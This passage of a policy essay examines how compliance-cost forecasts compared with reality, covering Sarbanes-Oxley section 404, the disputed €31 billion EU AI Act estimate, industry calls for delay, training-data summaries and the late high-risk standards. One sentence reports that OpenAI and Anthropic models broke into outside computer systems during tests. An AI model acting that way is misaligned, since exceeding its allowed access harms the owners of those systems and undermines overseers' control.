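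The mean total cost fell by 19% in a year, and the part of the audit fee that companies attributed to section 404 fell by 21%. The reform explains only part of the drop, because costs had already been falling as companies gained experience.

Companies complying for the first time are a better test, since they had no experience of their own. The SEC's survey found no clear fall in their costs. But a working paper by the accounting researchers Kinney and Shepardson, which the SEC cites, found that first-time compliance raised audit fees by an average of 114% in 2004, 100% in 2005 and 91% in 2006, then 54% in 2007, under the new standard. Auditors were probably getting more efficient each year, which could explain the earlier declines. The much larger drop in 2007 suggests that the old standard had made audits more expensive than necessary.

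Much of the cost persisted. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 98 companies that lost an exemption from auditor attestation between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it, and by another $47,000 the year after. GAO describes fees as levelling off, meaning they stopped rising much but did not return to the old level. The sample was too small to represent all companies.

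It is also unclear whether recurring costs have stayed flat since. In surveys by the consultancy Protiviti, companies' internal costs changed little from 2016 to 2023. But auditors and finance managers told GAO that costs had risen because the oversight board's inspectors wanted more documentation. A member of one company's audit committee said auditors spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. The board replied that its standard had not changed since 2007. Both accounts could be true, because auditors may do more work under the same standard if they expect inspectors to criticise them.

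Forecasters who rely on first-year data can therefore overestimate or underestimate the cost of a rule. If a rule costs a company €1 million in its first year and €400,000 in each later year, it costs €2.6 million over five years. A critic who multiplies the first-year cost by five would estimate €5 million, and a supporter who treats it as a one-off would estimate €1 million.

### Surveys by the companies that pay

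Financial Executives International (FEI) represents the managers whose companies paid these costs, so its numbers deserve some suspicion. But its surveys valued employees' time at only $50 an hour, while the SEC's economists used $121 and the SEC's original estimate used $200. The *FEI Survey* (2008) reported an average total cost of $1.7 million for 2007, including 11,100 hours of employees' time. At $121 an hour, the total would have been about $2.5 million, slightly above the SEC's own average for the year after the reform.

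The surveys are less reliable as a record of trends because different companies answered each year. The 2008 survey reported that the auditors' fee for section 404 had fallen by 5.4%, to $846,000, which implies a fee of about $894,000 for 2006. But a year earlier Financial Executives International had reported an average of $1.2 million for 2006. Comparing the two headline figures would have shown a fall of about 30%, mostly because the respondents had changed.

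The SEC's survey was better. About 35% of companies responded, against around 5% in most other studies, and the audit fees they reported roughly matched those in their official filings. But the largest cost for companies with an auditor's attestation was employees' time, which nobody could verify. Many companies kept no separate record of hours spent on section 404, and the survey did not ask whether they had hired people or given existing staff more to do.

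The warnings about small companies remain mostly untested. When Cox testified in 2007, about 5,000 smaller companies still did not need an auditor's attestation. The SEC kept postponing the requirement, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. In 2026 the SEC proposed requiring attestation only from companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares, according to *SOX 404(b) Changes*, a summary by the accounting firm Frazier & Deeter. A 2006 GAO study, described by Fox News, found that the smallest companies paid $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while the largest paid 13 cents. Section 404 cannot explain that gap, because it did not yet apply to the smallest companies.

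### Outside dependence and unclear rules

FEI's first-year figures suggest that almost all of the error in the companies' forecasts came from work done and priced by outside vendors and auditors. Spending on consultants, software and other vendors was 66% above the July 2004 forecast, and auditors' fees were 58% above it. These percentages imply that the companies had expected to spend about $1.28 million internally. They spent $1.34 million, only about 5% more. The comparison is rough, since the two surveys may have reached different companies.

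The railroads had the same difficulty with time instead of money. They could plan their own installation work, but not the FCC's reviews, their suppliers' software or their neighbours' progress. Vinyl chloride producers had been in a much stronger position because most of the work was inside their own plants. The railroads could not do without radio spectrum, but a missing outside input does not always make a deadline impossible. For example, companies may be able to do without the European standards for high-risk AI systems.

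Suppliers and auditors were also new to the work. PTC servers were still unfinished less than three years before the railroads' deadline. Auditors received their first standard in the year they had to apply it, and the SEC had delayed the start of section 404 partly to give companies more time to find outside help. This doesn't establish that there were too few auditors, since fees could have risen simply because each audit took more hours than anyone had expected. The first audits of AI developers would carry the same risk.

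Unclear wording mattered mainly for section 404. The rail law was fairly specific about the accidents that PTC had to prevent, so the railroads' delays had other causes. Under section 404, an auditor who tested too few controls risked blame for the next accounting scandal, while the client paid for any unnecessary tests. Managers had a similar reason to document everything. The 2007 guidance was meant to spare them "excessive testing and documentation", and companies' average spending on outside advisers fell by 29% the following year.

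## The €31 billion estimate for the EU AI Act

The €31 billion estimate cannot be compared with actual bills, as the SEC's forecast eventually was for listed companies, because the EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. But anyone can check the assumptions behind it. The estimate covered the five years from 2021 to 2025. A think tank produced it by reworking a study for the European Commission, and the researchers who wrote that study objected that the result was wrong. Trade associations were still drawing on the Commission study in March 2026.

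### A €170,000 system and a 17% cost

The numbers originate in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The study assumes a typical AI system worth €170,000 and lists the work needed to meet five requirements, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness.

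The work took 343 hours, which cost about €11,000 at €32 an hour. Security testing, extra data and a fifth of an employee's time added €18,300. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17.2% of the system's value.

That percentage applies to a company that isn't already doing any of the work. The study also allowed for existing practice, assuming that it could save a company at most half the cost. The estimated average saving rose from about 9% in 2020 to 36% in 2025, which brought the cost down to 11% of the system's value. But the researchers inferred what companies were already doing from how heavily each industry used data, without measuring it, so the 11% is also a rough guess.

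They then assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, while stating that the true share was "unknown".

Some of the study's other choices probably made its estimates too low. Most of the experts at the team's workshop said that €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. If the true wage were twice as high, the 17% would become 31%. The study also left out most legal fees and the cost of waiting for certification before selling a product. Its projection for the whole economy treats the €29,277 as an annual cost but applies it only to the systems that each year's AI spending would buy. If a system bought in 2021 still needed the same work in 2023, the projection leaves out the 2023 cost.

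The study separately estimated the cost of a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and documents its products. The figures came from two interviews with a health software expert at Philips, who described a medical device company with 100 employees. If the company had no system, setting one up and getting one product through the conformity assessment would cost €193,000 to €330,000. Keeping the system running would cost another €71,400 a year, mostly for one full-time employee. If the company only needed to upgrade an existing system, the initial cost would be €118,000 to €175,000.

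The researchers also scaled these figures down for a company with 50 employees. Its first-year cost, including running costs, would be €216,000 to €319,000 if it had no quality system and €159,000 to €202,000 if it already had one.

### From 17% to €31 billion

The regulatory news service DataGuidance dropped the main qualification to the 17% figure almost at once. Its headline put the cost of compliance at 17% of total AI investment, without mentioning existing practice or the limit to high-risk systems.

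In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* by its analyst Benjamin Mueller. Mueller claimed that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

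The €31 billion matches one row of the 2021 study. Renda and colleagues had calculated what the EU would pay if the rules covered every AI system and no company already did any of the work. In their high-growth scenario, the annual costs were:

- €2.7 billion in 2021
- €3.8 billion in 2022
- €5.5 billion in 2023
- €7.9 billion in 2024
- €11.4 billion in 2025

These add up to €31.3 billion. The study used this row as a step towards its estimate for high-risk systems, which appears a few pages later.

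The Center's other widely repeated figure was a cost of up to €400,000 for a small or mid-sized company with one high-risk product. This appears to be the highest set-up cost of €330,050 plus €71,400 for a year's running costs, a total of €401,450. According to Tech Monitor, the Center applied the figure to companies with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, but the study's example company had 100 employees. The study's highest estimate for a company of 50 was €319,000.

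### The rebuttal and the reply

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the study team's reply in September 2021, said the Center had applied the cost of the high-risk duties to all AI investment and had ignored what companies already did. It also objected to treating whole sectors, such as education and health, as high-risk. In education, for example, the draft Act's high-risk category covered systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not every use of AI in a school.

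When the Commission raised similar objections, Mueller told Tech Monitor that the Commission's 10% share was arbitrary. He said that the sectors with high-risk uses made up as much as 35% of the European economy, that the Act's definitions were vague, and that regulators could add to the list of high-risk uses later. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, he said the debate was essentially about what fraction of systems would count as high-risk.

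Mueller was right that the share was uncertain, and CEPS accepted that researchers could reasonably challenge its 10% figure. But his €31 billion estimate assumes a share of 100%, which nobody had proposed. Even his own figure of 35% would have cut the total by about two-thirds.

He also replied that if companies already made their systems accurate and robust, that undermined the need for a law. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims large benefits from the Act, but it doesn't justify counting work that companies would do anyway as a cost of the law.

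The study's own projections show how much each assumption matters. All of these totals are for the EU from 2021 to 2025 in the high-growth scenario:

| Share of AI systems covered | Existing practice | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | €31.3 billion |
| 35% | none | €11.0 billion |
| 10% | none | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | the study's allowance | €2.4 billion |
| 10%, with conformity assessment added | the study's allowance | €4.4 billion |

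Correcting the scope alone reduces the €31 billion total by 90%. Allowing for existing practice takes off 23% of the remainder, so scope was by far the larger error. Supporters of the Act who quote the resulting €2.4 billion would also be making a mistake, though a smaller one, because that figure leaves out the cost of the conformity assessment.

The €4.4 billion figure is also shaky because it assumes that outside certifiers would examine every high-risk product individually. Experts told the researchers that certifiers of medical devices rarely do this for software, partly because they fear the legal consequences of missing a defect.

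The five years in Mueller's total have passed without the high-risk duties applying. Mueller used projections from the study, which had assumed that the law would take effect in 2022. The total therefore can't be tested against actual costs, and the delay doesn't show that compliance is cheap. The total's scope was also wrong from the start, because even the 2021 draft did not apply the high-risk duties to all AI.

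### How many systems are high-risk

The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, but later studies of startups have found higher shares. Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) covered 113 European AI startups and put the share at 33% to 50% of their systems. The law was still a draft then, and the final version exempts systems that are on the list of sensitive uses but pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, *European AI Standards*, 2025).

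A larger study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used the final law. It collected public descriptions of 628 German AI startups and classified their products using a language model and then human review. Of the 559 startups it could classify, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk. The institute concluded that the Commission's range did not apply to German AI startups.

However, the Commission's range was a share of applications, while the institute counted a startup as high-risk if any of its uses was. The startups had about four uses each. If each high-risk startup had only one high-risk use, about 6.5% of all uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. If all of their uses were high-risk, the share would be about 25%. The institute also did not consider the exemption for systems without significant risk, which would lower the count.

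Startups may also differ from the larger companies that account for much of the spending on AI. The 10% figure could well be too low, but the evidence does not show by how much. If 25% of AI spending went on high-risk systems, the table's €3.1 billion would become €7.8 billion, still a quarter of the Center's total.

### The numbers return in 2026

The old figures reappeared in March 2026, while the EU was negotiating changes to the Act, including a delay. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology and manufacturing companies, wanted fewer duties for products already covered by other safety laws. Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), argued for this in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, published in The Parliament Magazine.

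Neither the article's text nor its reference list explains the €31 billion in the headline. The figure matches the Center's 2021 total, and the magazine may have chosen it for the headline. The article also criticizes the EU for making only 7.5% of the world's AI investment, whereas the 2021 calculation assumed that the EU had 22% of the market. With a 7.5% share and everything else unchanged, the €31 billion would fall to about €11 billion. The headline figure is therefore hard to reconcile with the 7.5% share, although the two percentages may be based on different definitions of AI investment.

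The article's main text also gives what it calls DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year to comply with the Act. DIGITALEUROPE had already published this figure in *The Executive Brief* (2025), which assumes that 10% of AI products are covered and cites the 2021 study in a note. The €3.3 billion estimate is therefore not independent of the one behind the headline.

DIGITALEUROPE also appears to have mistaken the study's global cost for the European one. In the study's high-growth scenario, a 10% share costs the EU €726 million in 2025, while €3.3 billion is the cost for the whole world. Using the global figure would make the EU burden about four and a half times too large. Even with the conformity assessment included, the study's figure for the EU is €1.45 billion. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* then repeated the €3.3 billion in a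 passage that did not mention the 10% assumption.

The day before the article appeared, more than 40 trade associations sent EU lawmakers a letter, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). It said that a small or mid-sized company developing a high-risk system could face initial costs of up to €319,000, then up to €150,000 a year, and that further studies put the initial cost at €600,000.

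The €319,000 is the 2021 study's highest first-year estimate for a company with 50 employees and no quality management system. The letter attributes it to the Commission's own analysis, although the study says it reflects only its authors' views. The figure is also an odd choice, because the letter argues on behalf of makers of machinery and medical devices who already follow strict product safety rules. These companies are the most likely to have a quality system, and for them the study's range was €159,000 to €202,000. The letter gives no source for the €150,000 a year, which is more than double the study's €71,400.

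The letter and the article both cite Kilian and colleagues for the €600,000, but they explain the sum differently. The article's reference list gives €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. Together these make €600,000, but the article calls the whole amount an initial cost and adds annual costs of up to €150,000.

The letter instead describes the €600,000 as the 2021 figure plus costs that the study did not fully capture. These include about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, more than €200,000 for outside certification, and 10% to 20% of managers' time. Adding just the staff and certification to €319,000 gives €619,000. But the €319,000 already included €62,400 for a compliance employee and about €88,000 for outside audits and reviews. If the newer amounts replace the old ones, the total is about €470,000. That is still much more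 than the study's estimate, so the older figure may still have been too low, as the letter claims.

The newer figures also need some caution. Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that intended to comply while the technical standards were still unfinished, so nobody could yet have measured the cost of following the final versions. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI Association, and one of his co-authors also works at the testing company. They know the work well, but companies that sell testing may gain if customers expect it to be expensive.

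The letter's profit prediction also has a precedent. The letter says that costs of €600,000 would reduce smaller companies' profits by 30% to 40%. According to The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021), the Center had linked a 40% fall in profits to its figure of €400,000. That implies a company with a profit of €1 million, and a cost of €600,000 would reduce that company's profit by 60%. The letter does not say what profit its percentages are based on.

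A week later, CECIMO's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) reproduced the letter without the footnotes on a machine-tool association's website, so readers had to open the full document to learn where the €600,000 figure came from.

### What companies have spent so far

No one seems to have published figures on what companies have actually spent to prepare for the high-risk duties. In the 2022 startup survey, about half of the respondents expected costs of €160,000 to €330,000 and 19% expected more, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. These answers are close to the 2021 study's range but do not confirm it, because the startups were forecasting the costs of an unfinished law.

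DIGITALEUROPE's brief reports that members' overall compliance costs, across every law they had to follow, rose by 13% in five years, based on a 2024 survey of 109 companies. The brief has more precise figures for NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law. For instance, an IT consultancy with about 2,300 employees has a team of seven for NIS2 and pays €100,000 a year for outside audits. Similar records for the AI Act, even from a few companies, would be more useful than another projection from the 2021 study.

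Newer research from Germany describes the compliance burden but does not establish how large it is. A study announced by the KI Bundesverband (2025), the German AI Association, found that documentation and compliance work disproportionately burdened startups and smaller companies. appliedAI Institute for Europe still relied on the 2021 range of €216,000 to €319,000, called the actual cost uncertain, and urged the EU to revisit its assumptions.

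The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a newer figure, forecasting that a package of changes to EU digital law could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package covers data and cybersecurity as well as AI, so the €5 billion is not an estimate of what the AI Act costs. The Commission also made the forecast in advance, and it wanted the package to pass.

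An abandoned product is a real cost that would not appear in any compliance budget, and the 2021 study did not try to estimate such losses. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production stopped at night because animals kept triggering its safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but abandoned the project after looking at what the Act would require. The article does not name the manufacturer, so outsiders cannot check whether the camera would have counted as high-risk or what else influenced the decision.

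## The request to delay the EU AI Act

On 3 July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies asked the European Commission to pause two sets of duties in the AI Act for two years. The duties for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, were due to start a month later, and those for high-risk systems in August 2026. The EU postponed only the high-risk duties. Because the same executives made the same request about both, the outcome for general-purpose models gives some indication of how far to trust their warning about high-risk systems.

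The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published the letter, which now lists 58 signatories. Most run companies that use AI or build it into products, such as Airbus, Carrefour and Mercedes-Benz. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which develop general-purpose models, also signed. Robert Kilian signed for the German AI Association. Trade associations later cited his study for their €600,000 cost figure.

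The executives asked for a two-year pause because standards and guidelines were still unfinished, and because a pause would leave time for "further simplification of the new rules". Only the first reason concerns whether companies could meet the deadline. A company that could comply on time might still want simpler rules, and a pause would give it more time to lobby for them.

The Commission refused the request but left open the possibility of a later delay. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission ruled out a general grace period "at this stage". RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause the rules if standards and guidelines were not ready.

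### The duties that went ahead

From 2 August 2025, a company that released a new general-purpose model in the EU had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers of the most advanced models also had to notify the Commission and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, the large-scale dangers specific to those models.

The executives were right that the guidance was late. The Commission published its Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, a week after the letter and 23 days before the duties began. Independent experts wrote the Code, which is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign and follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the law. The official template for the training summary came out on 24 July, nine days before the duties began.

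The Commission refused to pause the general-purpose duties, but it could not fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers therefore had a year without penalties. This makes the comparison with high-risk systems less direct, because the general-purpose duties included a kind of delay from the start.

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed, although they had asked for a two-year pause. Google also signed, although it was one of several companies that had wanted a grace period to comply with the Code, as Kroet reported in *Europe's top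 CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*.

### What developers published

A company's signature is only a promise to comply, so it is weak evidence that the company did. The training summary is a better test because the law requires developers to publish it. Developers use a six-page template to report where their training data came from, which websites their crawlers visited, and how they removed illegal content. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has searched for and graded these summaries.

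*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found only five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026, almost six months after the template for them appeared. None came from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models since the template appeared. All of the early summaries came from small or open-source projects, according to *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (ADAPT Centre, 2026).

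The large developers published their summaries once the Commission could fine them. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated five days after the enforcement powers began, reports that the number of summaries had risen to 39. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 by early December, when the lab believed that another 46 models still needed one. At both dates, about a third of the models that the lab thought the rule covered had no summary.

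The tracker gives each summary one grade for transparency and one for usefulness to people such as copyright holders, from A+ down to F. These are its results for seven developers:

| Developer | Signed the July letter | Signed the Code | Summaries graded | Usual grades | Models thought to lack one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | yes | yes | 5 | C and C | 2 |
| Black Forest Labs | yes | yes | 1 | B and C | 4 |
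| OpenAI | no | yes | 6 | C+ and D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | no | yes | 8 | C and D+ | 6 |
| Google | no | yes | 2 | C+ and C | 14 |
| xAI | no | safety chapter only | 2 | C or C+, and C | 0 |
| Meta | no | no | 3 | C and D+ | 0 |

Signing the Code made little visible difference. Meta's summaries got the same grades as most of Anthropic's, and the lab did not list any Meta model as missing one. The lab counted 14 Google summaries as missing partly because Google sometimes publishes one document for a whole family of models, and the lab thinks different models need separate summaries. The grades also depend on the lab's own reading of the law, which no court or regulator has confirmed. Some gaps are clear, however. The template calls for the names of the websites a company crawled, but in August the lab found that no developer had given them. Mistral had not identified its crawler, so website owners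 could not tell when it was collecting their content.

The highest grades went to small projects such as Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France. If they could fill in the form within months, large companies did not need two years. In March 2026, an official of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that the large developers were delaying, each waiting for another to publish first.

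That explanation fits the dates, but large companies may also have had more to lose by describing their data. A company facing copyright lawsuits may give evidence to the people suing it, while a developer of an open model reveals little. That risk would be a reason to dislike the duty, but more time to comply would not remove the risk.

The requested two-year delay was longer than companies needed to prepare the training summary. A shorter extension would have been easier to defend, since a company releasing a model in the first week of August 2025 had hardly any time to use the template.

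### Safety duties and enforcement

Nobody outside the companies and the Commission can check the safety duties in the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The frameworks grew out of an international summit in 2024, so the study does not measure compliance with the AI Act. But it suggests that publishing a framework is not much better evidence than signing the Code.

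In November 2026, several campaign groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders to complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Verification would require staff as well as legal powers. A report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

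During the year without fines, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discussed safety practices with each developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says these dialogues are still its first choice. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn.

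The Commission has mostly used its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor taken part in the informal talks. In August the AI Accountability Lab had found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December it had also found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The requests may have prompted these later summaries, but the Commission has not said which companies received requests.

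*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. In November, the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how they had changed their safety practices in response. A request for information comes before any formal investigation, so it does not establish that a company broke the law.

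### What was missing for high-risk systems

The high-risk duties had no equivalent of the Code of Practice. Companies were waiting for several things that only public or standards bodies could supply:

| What companies lacked | Who had to supply it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | deadlines of April and August 2025 missed, first standard published in October 2026 |
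| National authorities to enforce the rules | member states, by August 2025 | only a limited number of states had finished by February 2026 |
| Bodies to certify products | member states | late |
| Official guidance | the Commission | core documents still pending in February 2026 |

The standards were delayed the longest. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, more than a year before the EU finished the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) records that the standards bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. When the standard on quality management was published in October 2026, the others were still in development.

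The Commission's timetable was also an advance estimate, and it was too optimistic. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) argues that serious work on the standards could start only once the law was final, in mid-2024. That would have left the standards bodies less than a year to meet the first deadline. The first standard arrived about 18 months after that deadline.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Under the proposal, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other suitable tools were available, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products after twelve months. Even if the tools were not ready, the duties would have started by 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and by 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

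Parliament and the member states kept those two dates but dropped the link to the standards. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies not to count on another extension if the standards are late again.

### Whether companies could have complied without standards

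DIGITALEUROPE wrote in February 2026 that compliance was "not realistically possible" without standards, guidance and authorities. Its own paper calls harmonised standards voluntary, though most companies prefer to use them. Since a company can comply without them, there is reason to doubt that a lack of standards makes compliance impossible.

The duties on general-purpose models also count against the strong reading. By October 2026 they had applied for more than a year, although the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for those models. Developers had the Code instead, which suggests that companies needed usable guidance but not necessarily a harmonised standard. The Commission might have shortened the delay by producing a similar code for high-risk systems, and its own proposal accepted that other tools could be used in place of standards.

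However, a single code would have been harder to write for high-risk systems. It would have had to cover hiring software, credit scoring, medical devices and machinery, made by far more companies than the few dozen that develop general-purpose models. The AI Office could hold individual talks with each leading model developer, but no regulator could do that for every firm with a high-risk product. Andreas Splittgerber, a lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here*, says the Act defines outcomes in broad terms and the standards were meant to give companies a clear list of ways to achieve them. Without such a list, a small firm would have to pay for legal advice and might still misjudge what the Act requires.

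The warning was strongest for products that need an outside certifier. DIGITALEUROPE reports that certifiers approved under older product laws were not always equipped, or willing, to assess AI as well. If no approved body will examine a product, its maker cannot get the certificate however much it spends, as manufacturers found with OSHA's power-press rule. For most stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, the Act lets the maker do the check itself, so a shortage of certifiers would not have prevented compliance.

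The EU did not always delay requirements when guidance was late. Another part of the Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated content. The Commission adopted its final guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties took effect. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for a 12-month grace period for all of them. Legislators gave four months, and only for marking the output of systems that were already on the market.

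Overall, the case for postponing the high-risk duties was much stronger than the case for postponing the general-purpose ones. The missing items were publicly documented, and companies were not mainly responsible for supplying them. But the claim that compliance was "not realistically possible" was too strong for many stand-alone systems, which firms could have made compliant at a higher cost and with more legal risk.

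### Lobbying and the systems that may escape

Critics argue that industry pressure shaped the delay. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites an analysis in which two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. A campaigner told Soares that one consultation had 11 or 12 participants, only one of them from civil society. In another session, officials used electronic polls to ask participants which provisions were unnecessarily burdensome for industry.

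These figures show who had access to the Commission, but not whether it would have decided differently without the lobbying. The harmonised standards were missing, and that alone could explain a delay. Lobbying is a more plausible explanation for the parts of the package that had nothing to do with standards. Niestadt reports the Commission's estimate that its proposal would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, came from removing companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, a duty that did not depend on the missing standards. The new dates for high-risk systems accounted for between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission published no separate impact assessment, saying the changes were technical.

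DIGITALEUROPE openly linked delay to lighter rules. It wanted the EU to pass the postponement first, as a separate law, so that legislators would have time to consider larger cuts to them. By the mid-1970s, American carmakers seeking delay had also shifted their arguments from whether they could meet the exhaust limits to whether the limits were worth having.

Critics also object that systems sold before the new dates may escape the Act's high-risk duties. Those duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, says a hiring tool launched before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

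This exemption was in the original Act, but the postponement added 16 months in which a company can launch a stand-alone system and keep it exempt. The recitals, the explanatory part of the amended law, say that authorities should judge each type and model as a whole. DIGITALEUROPE interprets this approach in the proposal to mean that a company can keep selling new copies of an exempt model after the deadline.

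Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that companies gain most from launching the riskiest systems early, because those systems carry the most duties. How many of the systems launched early stay exempt depends on what counts as a significant change. Companies update software often, so a strict definition would bring many older systems under the Act within a few years. DIGITALEUROPE wants limited updates not to count. Under either definition, a longer delay leaves more systems exempt, a drawback that the estimated savings do not include.

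### Who controls the pace of the standards

A warning that standards will be late is less convincing if the people giving it can delay them. Companies employ many of the experts who write European standards, including members of the joint CEN and CENELEC committee responsible for AI. DIGITALEUROPE took its forecast of the delays from a report by the committee's advisory group, which expected only a limited number of standards by mid-2026 and several others in late 2026 or 2027. That forecast now looks accurate or slightly optimistic, which is unsurprising because the group was close to the work.

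DIGITALEUROPE blames the slow progress on the novelty and complexity of the subject. Neither its paper nor the critics whom Soares interviewed offer evidence that company experts stalled on purpose. The timing also makes it less likely that stalling was the main cause. As long as the August 2026 deadline looked firm, companies that wanted to follow a standard had good reason to finish it quickly. The first missed deadline came three months before the July letter, and both came before the Commission proposed to tie the duties to the standards.

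That proposal would have reversed the incentive until the final dates, because each month of delay in the committee could have delayed the law by a month. Legislators removed that direct link by fixing the dates. But companies have now seen the EU postpone duties because standards were missing, and they may expect it to do so again. The best evidence of whether anyone is acting on that expectation would be the committee's records of who objected to each draft and how long each objection held it up.

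The industry group DIGITALEUROPE also wants the rules for AI in machinery and other regulated products moved into the laws for those products. Michael McNamara, Parliament's lead negotiator on the package, warned that this could delay the standards in those sectors.

A request for delay can also leave companies less ready, because those that expect a postponement have less reason to prepare. From November 2025 companies knew that a postponement was likely, but it did not become law until six days before the deadline. A company that hired staff and rewrote its procedures for August 2026 risked paying for them 16 months before its competitors. If many companies waited, more of them would have been unready in August 2026 than if the EU had ruled out a delay. Nobody seems to have measured how many waited.

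The same dispute could return in 2027. DIGITALEUROPE says that companies typically need at least 12 months to build a published standard into their products and procedures. If the standards bodies had delivered in April 2025, companies would have had enough time, with about 15 months before the original deadline. The new deadline is 2 December 2027, so any standard that arrives after 2 December 2026 will leave companies less than 12 months. The quality management standard arrived before that date, so companies that plan to follow it will have a weaker excuse for not having started.

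## California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most capable AI models, predicted that companies would leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction could not be tested directly. A milder law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It keeps some of SB 1047's duties but leaves out the parts that companies had objected to most, so it allows only a partial check of the 2024 warnings.

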